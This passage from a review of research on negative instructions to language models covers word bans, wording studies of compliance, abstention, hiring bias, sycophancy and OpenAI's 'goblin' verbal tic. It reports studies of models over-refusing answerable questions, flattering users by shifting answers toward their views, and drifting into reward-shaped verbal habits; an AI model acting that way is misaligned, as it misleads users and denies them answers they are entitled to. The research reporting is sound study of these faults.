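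The study's second experiment used the right control, a neutral sentence that mentions the same concept. Models that distinguished more sharply between the neutral and negative framings had a more persistent rebound, but this is a correlation across only nine models. A sharp distinction also doesn't imply that the ban backfired, because the distinction could also be sharp if the ban made the word much less likely than a neutral mention did. The result shows that models react to the "do not" and not just to the word, but it doesn't show that "do not mention sheep" makes "sheep" more likely than an ordinary remark about sheep would.

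Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, made a more direct comparison by giving Llama-3.1-8B and two other models of similar size the same writing tasks with a concept absent, requested or forbidden. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's activations whether a concept is present. When the ban described the concept without naming it, the average probe score in the Llama model was 0.14 with the concept absent, 0.55 with it forbidden and 0.77 with it requested. The scores of the other two models followed the same order. In a full ironic effect, the forbidden concept would score higher than the requested one, and they report that they didn't find this consistently. Since the probes averaged over the whole text, an intermediate score may show little more than that the model had processed the ban.

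The results on the outputs are weaker than they look because the method excluded outputs that broke the ban. The models named the concept in 10% of outputs when the prompt didn't mention it and in none when the prompt banned it, but the group with the ban has 375 outputs where the others have 408. If all 33 missing outputs were violations, the true rate with the ban was 8%, only slightly below the 10% without it.

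Ramnauth and Scassellati also report that outputs that obeyed the ban were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than outputs written without any ban, with a similarity of 0.285 against 0.273. But outputs from a control prompt that banned something unrelated, such as flowers, were closer still, at 0.297. Compared with an irrelevant ban, banning the concept moved the text away from it. The apparent leakage could be a side effect of adding any prohibition to the prompt.

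### Attention heads or feed-forward networks

The White Bear study and Rana's disagree about where in the model a ban fails. A transformer layer runs several attention operations in parallel, known as *heads*, and each can pick up different information from the context. The White Bear study tested every head in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, more than 1,000 in all. It concluded that early layers suppress the forbidden word and a small set of heads in the middle layers then amplifies it. Most heads had almost no effect, but a few changed the word's logit by as much as 4, enough to multiply its odds by about 55. Rana places the failure in the last six layers, where the feed-forward networks push the output towards the word and attention pushes against it, but too weakly when the ban fails.

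The heads that suppress a forbidden word may have a more general function than enforcing a ban. Some attention heads perform *copy suppression*. When earlier layers already predict a word that appears in the context, these heads lower that word's logit, which helps to prevent needless repetition. Other heads copy words from the context. Both kinds can act on a ban because it contains the forbidden word, and they might respond in much the same way if the sentence had no "do not" in it. So if removing a head makes the forbidden word more likely, that doesn't prove the head was processing the prohibition.

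Both accounts could be right about their own tasks. In the farm prompt, many animals would fit, and "sheep" stands out largely because the ban has just mentioned it. Attention would then amplify the word by copying it from the context. In Rana's prompts, the answer is usually a fact the model learned in training, such as the symbol for gold, and earlier interpretability research links recalling such associations to feed-forward networks. On this view, a ban can fail because either the prompt or the model's training supplies the word. Nobody seems to have tested this by running both kinds of prompt through one model with the same methods. The two studies used different models, and the White Bear study measured the next token after a distractor, whereas Rana also sampled complete answers.

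### Evidence from larger models

A search found no repetitions of either experiment on current large models. The closest work uses an instruction not to *think* about something, and measures activations instead of words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a method that finds, for each word in Claude's vocabulary, the pattern of activations that makes Claude more likely to say that word later. When Claude was told not to think about a concept, the concept's pattern was less active than when Claude was told to think about it, but much more active than when the prompt never mentioned it. Ramnauth and Scassellati found the same order in much smaller models. In Claude, patterns for words such as "damn" and "failure" often became active at the same time as the forbidden concept's pattern. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in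 Language Models*, interprets "damn" as a sign that the model was monitoring its own behaviour.

*Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* describes a similar test on 14 open models with between 0.3 and 235 billion parameters. The models copied out a sentence after being told to think, or not to think, about an unrelated word. When they were told not to, the word's representation stayed close to the level of words that the prompt never mentioned, though it was often slightly above it. This trace is much weaker than the one in Claude, but the researchers measured it differently, by comparing activations with a vector for each concept, so the difference may be due as much to the method as to the models. They found no clear trend with model size. They also tried prompts that mentioned the word in a plain affirmative or negative statement, such as one denying that the thing exists.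 The gap between the affirmative and negative versions was much smaller for these statements than for the instructions, so the models were responding to the instruction and not just to a negative word near the concept.

An active representation doesn't mean the word will appear in the output. Most of the Qwen and Gemma models in that test were likely to copy the sentence correctly under either instruction. The activation results make it plausible that a ban also activates the forbidden word's representation in large models, but they provide little evidence of how often the word appears in the output. The best figures on outputs from a large model are still those for GPT-4 in 2024, where the ban cut mentions from 33% to 13%.

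A developer can repeat the behavioural part of Rana's test without access to the model's activations, by comparing outputs from the prompt with and without the ban. Rare words are most worth checking, because the ban might make them more frequent. Detecting a rise from 1% to 5% of outputs takes about 280 independent outputs for each version of the prompt, at the usual significance level and power.

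## How the wording of a prohibition changes compliance

To keep a forbidden word out of a prompt, a writer can describe the wanted output instead. Developers often recommend this, but comparing the positive and negative wordings fairly is hard because both must allow exactly the same outputs. "Answer using exactly eight words" and "Do not use more or fewer than eight words" meet this condition. "Write in prose" and "Do not use bullet points" don't, since a table obeys the ban but isn't prose.

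### Older models and reversed questions

The best-known early result is from Jang, Ye and Seo (2023), *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* They gave GPT-3 models of four sizes 300 questions from each of nine datasets, using two prompts for each question. One prompt asked for the correct answer (or a natural ending to a story) and the other for the incorrect answer (or an unnatural ending). Larger models did better with the ordinary prompt and worse with the reversed one, and the average of the two scores stayed near 50%. On three of the datasets, Jang and colleagues also tested three 13-year-olds, who scored about 31 points higher than the models did with the best method for improving them.

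An average of 50% is what a model would score if it ignored the reversal. A model that picks the right option 80% of the time, whichever prompt it gets, scores 80% on the ordinary prompt and 20% on the reversed one. More generally, suppose that a model knows the answer to a share $a$ of two-option questions and takes account of the reversal in a share $u$ of cases. Its score on the reversed prompt is then

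$$s = ua + (1-u)(1-a)$$

If $u$ is 0.3, raising $a$ from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the score from 46% to 34%. If $u$ is 0.8, the same gain in knowledge raises the score from 56% to 74%. More knowledge therefore lowers the score unless the model follows the reversal at least half the time. *Beyond Positive Scaling* (2023) separates the same two abilities to explain why, as models get larger, their performance on negated questions can fall, rise, or fall and then recover.

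The reversed prompts contained words such as "incorrect" and "inappropriate", but none contained "do not". The result shows that those models missed a word that reversed the task, but it gives little reason to think they would have disobeyed a prohibition.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that performance recovered at large model sizes on six of eleven tasks where it had been falling as models grew. With a single worked example in the prompt, performance held steady or recovered on every task where it had steadily declined. However, *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reported that Google's larger PaLM models still scored below the small ones on one set of negated questions.

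Models of 2026 still have trouble with negated questions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" and counted how often a model that had answered the ordinary question correctly repeated that answer. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated it 40% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 52%, within a range of 37–71% across all eight models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the larger models now did better, with repeated answers falling from 61% to 53% to 37% as the models grew from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters. Models repeated themselves more often when they were more confident in the original answer, much as semantic pressure made bans fail in Rana's tests.

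A person asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" might well assume a typing error and answer "Madrid". Moral questions give a less artificial example of negation. In one scenario from *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), a soldier has orders to fire on a building that probably shelters both terrorists and civilians. The open-source models endorsed firing every time, whether or not the prompt contained a simple negation.

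A prompt can somewhat improve a model's understanding of negation. Barreto and Jana (2025), in *This is not a Disimprovement*, tested prompts built around a warning or a persona on questions that require reasoning about negation. In the best cases, accuracy rose by 3.17 points overall and by 25.14 points on a category they call distractor negation. These figures measure whether a model interprets a negated statement correctly, and a model could fail at that and still obey "Do not mention Madrid".

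### Six ways to ask for the same number of words

The most careful comparison of how wording affects obedience is WISE (Wording Invariance and Sensitivity Evaluation), from *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 100 short factual or explanatory requests, each with a target length of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and expressed each target in six ways. Thirteen models from seven companies each answered every version three times, and a program counted the words in the complete output. The main results exclude both Gemini models, which gave very short answers whatever the target, possibly because of a fault in how the software saved their outputs. The other eleven models together produced 3,300 outputs for each wording.

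| Instruction | Compliance rate | Average error in words |
|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% | 0.71 |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% | 1.00 |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% | 0.91 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% | 2.96 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% | 0.83 |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% | 0.67 |

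Compliance was 10.4 points lower with "Do not" than with the positive sentence (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 17.1), and 20.5 points lower with the worse of the two "Avoid" sentences (12.9 to 29.0). The double negative did as well as the positive sentence, and the other "Avoid" sentence matched it within the margin of error. This suggests that negation itself isn't the problem, since two negatives should then have done worse than one.

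The average loss from "Do not" came entirely from the eight models that complied less often with the positive sentence. Their average compliance fell from 43% with the positive sentence to 28% with "Do not". The other three models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 68% with both the positive sentence and "Do not", and 70% with "Never". But the worst "Avoid" sentence lowered compliance by 20 points for GPT-5.5 and 17 points for Sonnet 4.6.

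GPT-5.5 ran with reasoning effort set to none, so it couldn't draft an answer and count the words before responding. That probably lowered its compliance with every wording, and it may have made the wording matter more. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says GPT-6 Astra doesn't support this setting, and Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2. WISE can't show how sensitive these newer models are to wording.

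### What the controls rule out

Zhan and colleagues then tested two more positive sentences on nine of the models.

| Instruction | Compliance rate |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 54.9% |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words. | 48.2% |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N. | 36.7% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 33.8% |

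The third sentence contains no negation, but compliance with it fell 18 points, nearly as much as with the "Avoid" sentence. Claude Opus 4.8 reversed the usual order, complying 83% of the time with the "Avoid" sentence and only 36% with the third.

Zhan and colleagues attribute the 18-point loss to length and to the late position of the target. Position seems a doubtful explanation, because the number comes late in both sentences. It is the tenth of eleven words in the sentence that scored 48.2% and the last of twelve in the one that scored 36.7%. A clearer difference is that only the higher-scoring sentence contains the phrase "exactly N words".

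The same phrase separates the good wordings from the bad in the rest of the study. To see whether the trouble was limited to one odd sentence, Zhan and colleagues tried four more ways of avoiding or excluding other word counts. The weakest was "Use no word count except N", at 18.7%. Grouping all ten wordings that the eleven models received by how they state the target gives three separate ranges:

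| How the sentence states the target | Number of wordings | Compliance rates |
|---|---|---|
| "exactly N words" | 3 | 47–50% |
| "N words", without "exactly" | 4 | 34–41% |
| N without "words" after it | 3 | 19–29% |

This could explain why the double negative worked. A model that ignored "Do not fail to" would still have "answer using exactly eight words" in its prompt, so missing the negation does no harm here, whereas it greatly lowered the scores in Jang's test. The pattern is only a hypothesis, because it emerged after the results were known and the wordings differ in other ways. A prompt such as "The total length of your answer should be exactly N words" would be an easy way to test it.

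Ambiguous wording doesn't seem to explain the low scores. All five people who judged "Your answer should have no length other than N words" took it to require exactly N words, yet models' compliance was 12.2 points lower than with the positive sentence.

Changing the wording also changed which model ranked first. With "Use no word count except N", 24.1% of model pairs swapped order, excluding ties. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first to fifth, and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third. A developer who chooses a model from a benchmark with a single wording may therefore be choosing partly for how well the model follows that wording.

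### Keywords, ranges and JSON

Exact word counts are an unusual requirement, so Zhan and colleagues also tested three others. They worded each one as a positive instruction, as a direct prohibition and as an instruction to avoid something. The table gives average compliance across six models.

| Requirement | Positive | "Do not" | "Avoid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a given keyword exactly once | 77.4% | 55.3% | 44.3% |
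| Write 8 to 12 words | 89.4% | 85.8% | 80.6% |
| Return only JSON with the requested fields | 13.1% | 16.1% | 20.6% |

The keyword test is the closest to banning a word. Models seldom failed it by using the keyword twice. With "Avoid" they usually left the keyword out, and the share of outputs without it rose from 23% to 59% in the analysis that included Gemini 2.5 Flash. This may be because a sentence that combines "avoid" with a keyword looks much like a ban on that keyword. GPT-4o mini's compliance fell from 70% to 9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's stayed at about 90%.

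For JSON, a strict data format, "Avoid" had the best average score. Zhan and colleagues take this as evidence that avoidance wording isn't always harmful. But the average depends on one model, GPT-4o mini, which scored 7% with the positive wording and 55% with "Avoid". Four of the other models scored close to zero whatever the wording, and DeepSeek Chat did slightly worse with either negative form. Without GPT-4o mini, the averages for all three wordings are about 14%. The JSON result therefore shows that one small model reacted strongly to the wording, but it is weak evidence about models in general.

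WISE is indirect evidence about ordinary bans, such as a ban on "it is important to note", because none of these tests involved a banned phrase. "Do not use more or fewer than eight words" rules out every length but one, so it means the same as "Use exactly eight words". A phrase ban rules out a tiny fraction of possible reviews, and no positive instruction describes exactly the reviews that remain.

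### What developers advise

Anthropic's guide says, "Tell Claude what to do instead of what not to do", and suggests replacing "Do not use markdown in your response" with a request for smoothly flowing prose paragraphs. A sample prompt later in the same list combines both kinds of instruction. It describes the desired prose but also includes "DO NOT use ordered lists" and "NEVER output a series of overly short bullet points". The guide gives no compliance rates for either kind.

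*The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a change to the system prompt of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic replaced the rule "Never write multi-paragraph docstrings" (descriptions placed inside the code) with an instruction to match the surrounding code, including how many comments it has. Anthropic measured no loss on its coding evaluations, but it had removed over 80% of the prompt at the same time, so the result can't be attributed to this one change. The two rules also differ in content, since the new one allows long comments in heavily commented projects, where the old one required short ones. Anthropic made the change because the old rule was sometimes wrong, and a positively worded rule with the same content would have been wrong just as often.

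Similar rewrites in other guides also change the content of the instruction. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) replaces "Do not make the answer verbose" with a request for three bullets of under twenty words each. The new version may well work better, but probably because it specifies a length. The tutorial keeps prohibitions for firm limits, such as a ban on exposing private data.

*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that compliance was above 99% when an instruction matched what a model would have done anyway, and 9.3 points lower when the instruction went against the model's habits. Prohibitions usually target a habit, so positive instructions may look better partly because they tend to make easier demands.

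Anthropic's other advice is to give a reason for a ban. Its example replaces "NEVER use ellipses" with a sentence explaining that a text-to-speech engine will read the response aloud and can't pronounce them. The reason also covers cases that the ban leaves out, such as arrows or emoji, which are hard to read aloud too. Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering for 2026* (2025) does the same with a ban on bullet points, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* says that the model tends to perform better when it understands the intent behind a request. The advice is plausible, but none of these guides reports a test of it. A fair test would need a control sentence of the same length, because the explained version of the ellipsis ban is several times longer.

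OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises against unnecessary absolute rules and reserves words such as ALWAYS and NEVER for things that must hold every time, such as safety rules and required output fields. For judgement calls, such as when to search again, it recommends stating what the decision depends on. One of its sample prompts nevertheless begins "You must always start with an intermediary update".

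In WISE, compliance with "Never" and "Do not" differed by less than two points. This result is compatible with OpenAI's advice, which is mainly about models obeying a rule when the writer would have wanted an exception, because a compliance rate counts those outputs as successes. Anthropic similarly warns that its anti-bullet sample prompt can suppress structure that the content needs on Claude Fable 5.1, which already uses little formatting. Anthropic also advises softening "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" to "Use this tool" for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, because forceful wording can make them use tools too often.

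OpenAI's guides for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 don't include the advice about absolute words. *Using GPT-5.6* reports a rise of roughly 10–15% in scores on a sample of internal coding tests, but that figure compares shorter system prompts with longer ones and doesn't isolate the effect of negative wording. Neither company has published a controlled comparison of positive and negative wording in these guides.

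### Rewriting the ban in the memo prompt

The memo prompt says, "Do not use the phrase 'it is important to note'." Three rewrites follow from the advice above:

| Version | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Positive | Begin each sentence with the point it makes. |
| Ban and replacement | Do not use the phrase "it is important to note". Begin with the point that would have followed it. |
| Ban with a reason | The head of the department reads quickly, so do not delay a point with phrases such as "it is important to note". |

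The positive version avoids naming the prohibited phrase and also covers "it is worth noting". But it is less precise. It doesn't cover the prohibited phrase in the middle of a sentence, and it might make the review monotonous if the model applied it to every sentence.

A prompt can keep an exact ban and also tell the model what to do instead. OpenAI's sample prompt for GPT-6 lists phrases to avoid, including "it's worth noting", and then gives the instruction "State the intended action directly". *Compact Constraint Encoding* suggests that spelling out the steps for the replacement may improve compliance, but didn't test this.

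The version with a reason is the broadest because "phrases such as" extends it to any other phrase the model classifies as delaying the point. It suits a writer who dislikes the habit of delaying the point more than the exact words.

If the phrase must never appear, the original ban is the easiest to enforce, since a program can request a new draft whenever it finds a match. A writer choosing between the versions should count the exact phrase and its close relatives separately, because the positive version could reduce "it is worth noting" but let through more of the exact phrase than the original ban would.

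## Naming faults to avoid: invention, bias, flattery and verbal habits

A model can obey a ban on "it is important to note" by avoiding one string of words. "Do not invent figures" is harder to obey because the model has to recognise an invention while writing it. If the model writes "12", that figure is invented unless it appears in the memo, and the token itself doesn't show whether it does.

Each fault requires a different comparison. To catch an invention, the model has to compare its sentence with the memo or with what it learned in training. To avoid flattery, it has to assess the memo independently of what the author hopes to hear. Bias and verbal habits are harder to catch because a single output may not show them. Rejecting one job applicant isn't evidence of bias, and one odd metaphor does no harm. The pattern appears only across many outputs, and a model writing one response has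 no access to the others.

### Invention and permission to say "I don't know"

Hundreds of the prompts that Basmov and colleagues collected contain the warning "do not provide a wrong answer". A model that lacks the answer has nothing to write instead unless the prompt also includes an instruction to abstain.

*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts an invention whenever a model answers a question it should have declined. With an instruction to abstain, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini invented nothing on 50 items, while the older GPT-3.5-turbo had an invention rate of 6%. But GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also declined 10% of the questions they should have answered. A second test had 100 questions without supporting evidence, so declining was always right. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini declined all of them, and GPT-3.5-turbo declined 62. The second test measures only obedience, since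 a model that declined every question would also score perfectly.

Whether the instruction is worth its cost depends on how many questions have no answer. Let $u$ be the share of unanswerable questions, and suppose that the model would otherwise invent an answer to every one. If the instruction prevents all these inventions but loses 10% of the good answers, it prevents more inventions than it loses answers when

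$$u > 0.1\,(1-u), \qquad\text{that is, when } u > \tfrac{1}{11} \approx 9\%$$

If one invention does as much damage as ten missing answers, the threshold falls to about 1%. (The 10% itself is uncertain, because in a set of 50 items it can't represent more than five questions.)

A more detailed instruction may have fewer side effects. *AbstentionBench* (2025) used a system prompt that describes several situations in which a model should decline to answer, such as when a question provides insufficient evidence. Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often, without answering significantly fewer of the questions they should have answered. The prompt contains both a prohibition ("don't provide a guess") and an alternative ("I don't know"), so the result can't show which mattered.

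Some of the added caution may have little to do with uncertainty. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), adding an "Unknown" option made models abstain more often on questions that had an answer. Replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by 2.5 points on average and at most 6.2. The models evidently chose the extra option even without the word "unknown", though they may have treated any odd option as "none of the above". Testers should therefore count needless refusals as well as inventions.

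A prompt can also tie the warning to something the model can check. Anthropic's sample prompt for coding agents begins "Never speculate about code you have not opened" and requires the model to read any file the user mentions before answering. Recognising speculation takes judgement, but the context shows whether the model has opened the file. The same prompt also asks for "grounded and hallucination-free answers", which gives the model much less to act on. In the memo prompt, "Write 'not stated' where the memo gives no figure" would have a similar advantage over "Do not invent figures". Anthropic's guide gives no figures for the effect of its sample prompt.

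### Bias

Early results on bias were encouraging. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli et al., 2023) found that large models trained on human feedback gave less stereotyped answers when the prompt asked them to avoid bias. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin et al., 2023) tested Claude 2 on hypothetical decisions, such as those about loans and jobs. Prompts such as reminders that discrimination is illegal greatly reduced the differences in how the model treated demographic groups.

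Anti-bias instructions work less well in prompts that resemble real hiring. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) confirmed that existing instructions eliminated bias in simple tests. The researchers then added a company's name, location and culture, taken from its public careers page, without changing the instructions. With Meta's details in the prompt, versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o all showed a racial bias of 6–9% in their decisions about whom to interview. Results also varied with the wording of the instruction.

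A keyword search and an automated analysis found no mention of race or gender in the models' explanations, so someone reading the decisions one at a time would probably not have noticed the bias. Obeying the instruction would require access to the decision the model would have made if the same CV had carried a different name.

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), five models favoured women when they rated Japanese CVs, and a fairness instruction did not remove the preference. The study traced the effect mainly to the candidates' names. Using a program to delete the names before the model reads the CVs may be easier than asking the model to disregard them, though other details, such as attendance at a women's college, could still reveal gender.

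### Flattery

Flattery is part of a wider fault called *sycophancy*, in which a model shifts its answers towards what the user seems to want. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested a plain instruction against it in *Ask Don't Tell*. They wrote 40 debatable yes/no questions and turned each into statements of varying conviction, such as "Al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied, and two judge models scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15. The estimates below come from a statistical model of those scores. Lower estimates mean less sycophancy, but they aren't points on the 15-point scale.

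| What the replying model received | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| The statement | 1.13 |
| The statement and a request not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| The statement and a request to turn it into a question first | 0.16 |
| Only a question that another model made from the statement | −0.55 |

The instruction helped, but turning the statement into a question helped more. In the last row, the replying model never received the statement, so its input didn't show which answer would please the user. The row is therefore a poor test of whether models follow instructions, but the technique is useful, much like deleting names from CVs. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 also served as the judges, so they scored some of their own replies, which is a weakness of the study.

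The instruction can also backfire. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) followed debate questions with remarks such as "It is certainly the case" and measured how far each remark moved a model's answer. Adding "Do not be sycophantic. Do not let the user's premise influence your final answer" only partly reduced the effect in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and it increased the effect in Llama 4 Scout. The paper also reports that the instruction made Opus and Claude Haiku 4.5 over-correct and become more likely to disagree with the user.

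Adding ten worked examples to the instruction worked much better. Each example considers what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite. When the user sounded fairly certain, Llama had been about nine times as likely to say yes if the remark favoured yes as if it favoured no. With the examples, it was only 1.2 times as likely, and its score, the base-10 logarithm of this ratio, fell from 0.97 to 0.07.

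The comparison favours the longer prompt, because it let models write out five steps before answering, whereas models given the short instruction had to answer in a single token. A control that allowed free reasoning but didn't ask about the opposite view would show how much the extra reasoning contributed. The longer prompt also moved Haiku even further towards contradicting the user.

The best evidence on recent models comes from *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models in conversations where a simulated user sent five messages and pressed for agreement, praise or one-sided advice. A judge model scored sycophancy in 390 scenarios. In another 110, it scored whether the replies acknowledged the user's feelings, circumstances and choices. Failures to do so appear in the table as coldness.

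| System prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophancy | Gemini 3.8 Flash: coldness | GPT-6 Astra: sycophancy | GPT-6 Astra: coldness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy with warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

The accuracy prompt lowered sycophancy in all eight models, by 24 to 57 points. Coldness rose in all eight, and the rise was statistically significant in five. In Claude Fable 5.1, for example, coldness rose from 1.8% to 12.8%. A test that measured only sycophancy would not have detected the increase in coldness.

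The models may have become colder partly because the accuracy prompt also asked for a neutral tone. But a three-sentence accuracy prompt also made three of four models colder, and a version that explicitly allowed warmth still made two colder. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned the prompt in the last row by hand against their own scoring rules, so its results are probably optimistic. The baseline rates also come from unusually hard cases. The researchers drafted two scenarios for each combination of rule, topic and severity, and when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one, they kept that one.

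The accuracy prompt could have made models stubborn, but the judge never found a model refusing to change its view when the user supplied good evidence. (Since no model broke this rule under the baseline prompt either, the scenarios may have been too easy to reveal the problem.)

Several differences could explain why this prompt did so much better than "Do not be sycophantic" did in SWAY. The models were newer and could write full replies, and the prompt had rules for specific situations, such as holding a position under pressure. One of the prompts in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) has a similar rule: "Do not change your answer merely because the user pushes back." A model can check that rule against its earlier answer and the user's objection, whereas "Do not be sycophantic" requires it to work out what counts as sycophantic.

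### OpenAI's goblins

A verbal habit can come from training that had a different purpose. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models started mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

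OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time, but mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4. A second analysis found them concentrated among users who had selected a personality called Nerdy, whose system prompt asked for "playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses therefore had about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses.

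The system prompt was only part of the cause. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI used a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets, this reward scored outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same tasks without those words. The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which some of the model's rewarded outputs became examples for later training. The training examples for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

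OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. Employees who tested it in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added the instruction that Willison quoted. The instruction, which also covers "other animals or creatures", appears twice in the Codex prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*.

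OpenAI doesn't report how often the model mentioned creatures before and after it added the instruction, so its post doesn't show how well the instruction worked. The post does include a command that starts Codex with every line about goblins removed. Someone with access to GPT-5.5 in Codex could use it to compare how often the model mentions creatures with and without those lines.

### Lists of stock phrases and what replaces them

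OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 warns that GPT-6 Astra may repeat phrases across sessions, and its sample prompt lists many to avoid. Some are fixed strings that a program can count, such as "delve" and "Bottom Line:". Others are patterns, such as "This isn't about X. It's about Y." The prompt also forbids "vague qualifiers", and identifying those takes judgement. The list includes words that some documents may need, such as "leverage" in a memo about company debt or "foster" in one about child welfare. OpenAI advises developers to evaluate the prompt on their own model and gives no measurements of its effect.

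The Codex prompt for GPT-5.5 banned the formula "I will do X, not Y" as a platitude, and the GPT-6 prompt bans "X, not Y" again. Since an instruction doesn't change a model's parameters, a trained habit can return whenever a prompt leaves the instruction out.

A model that follows such a list may adopt another cliché. In its sample prompt for web design, Anthropic tells Claude to avoid overused fonts such as Arial, Inter and Roboto, then warns it that it still tends to converge on common choices such as Space Grotesk.

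For example, suppose a model uses Inter for 60% of its websites, Space Grotesk for 20% and twenty other fonts for 1% each. If a ban eliminates Inter and the other fonts keep their relative probabilities, Space Grotesk rises from 20% to 50%, so half the websites still look alike even though the ban worked. Banning Space Grotesk as well would spread the choices evenly in this example, but in practice there would probably be a third favourite.

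The goblin instruction covers all animals and creatures, which partly guards against the model swapping one creature for another. But Gizmodo's writer suspected that GPT-5.5 was using "goblin" as a filler word like "thingy". If so, the model might replace it with a filler that isn't a creature. A tester should therefore compare the frequencies of all words and short phrases with and without the instruction, because counting only the listed phrases would show the improvement and miss any replacement.

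Naming the unwanted item can also be less effective than describing its category. When thinking is switched off, Claude Opus 5 occasionally includes internal tags in its visible answer. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* recommends a general rule against internal tags, because instructions that name the thinking tags work less well. Telling the model not to think makes the tags appear more often. The guide gives no rates.

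### Obeying too literally

A model can also apply an instruction more strictly than the writer intended. Someone who gets too many trivial comments on their code might add "only report high-severity issues" to the review prompt. Anthropic warns that Opus 5 might follow this literally and report less. The company recommends asking for every issue and filtering the list in a separate pass.

The separate pass helps because the model can misjudge severity. For example, it might find twenty problems, five of them serious, and rate one of the five as minor. With the restriction in the prompt, the user sees four serious problems and has no sign of the fifth, whereas a separate filter leaves the fifth in the full list, where a person can find it.

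"Do not flatter" could similarly remove deserved praise from the memo review. A test of that instruction should therefore include good memos as well as poor ones. If it used only poor memos, a model that criticised everything would appear to have improved.

### Instructions to ignore something

Some instructions to resist an influence hardly change a model's output. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four models an impossible data-submission task. With every action, the model had to rate its own "aversiveness" from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). Szeider treats these ratings only as outputs, not as evidence of feelings. One tool was described as relieving "processing strain" but had no effect on the task. After a model used this tool, the model's rating fell by 1.17 points on average.

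Szeider then instructed the models to base their ratings only on task progress and told them that words such as "strain" and "baseline" in the tool's text were cosmetic. This failed with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, whose ratings still fell after they used the tool. Neither drop differed significantly from the one without the instruction. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool altogether, so there was no drop to measure, and GPT-5.1 used it only 16 times, too few for a reliable result.

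The instruction could have helped slightly even for Grok. Grok's ratings fell by 1.38 points without the instruction and 1.12 with it, but they also fell by 0.57 after it used a neutral tool. Subtracting 0.57 from each leaves drops of 0.81 and 0.55, so the instruction might have removed about a third of the effect of the wording, but ten runs per condition are too few to tell.

Changing the misleading text reduced Grok's drop more than telling Grok to ignore it. When Szeider gave the tool a neutral description and left out the added instruction, Grok's drop shrank to 0.63 points, close to the result for the neutral tool. Gemini's drop stayed at about 1.6 points, perhaps because the tool's reply still contained the statement that the system had "returned to baseline".

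## Prohibitions on what an agent may do

An *agent* is a model working in a loop. It chooses an action, such as opening a file or sending an email, reads the result and chooses the next action. Suppose the writer gives the memo review to an agent with an email account and adds "Do not send the review to anyone but me." The agent reads that sentence at the start and may finish the review forty steps later, after its context has filled with files and tool results. Obeying may also conflict with the task, for instance if the agent finds that the head of the department is waiting for the review. Sending the review is also harder to undo than a bad phrase in a draft, because nobody can reliably recall an email.

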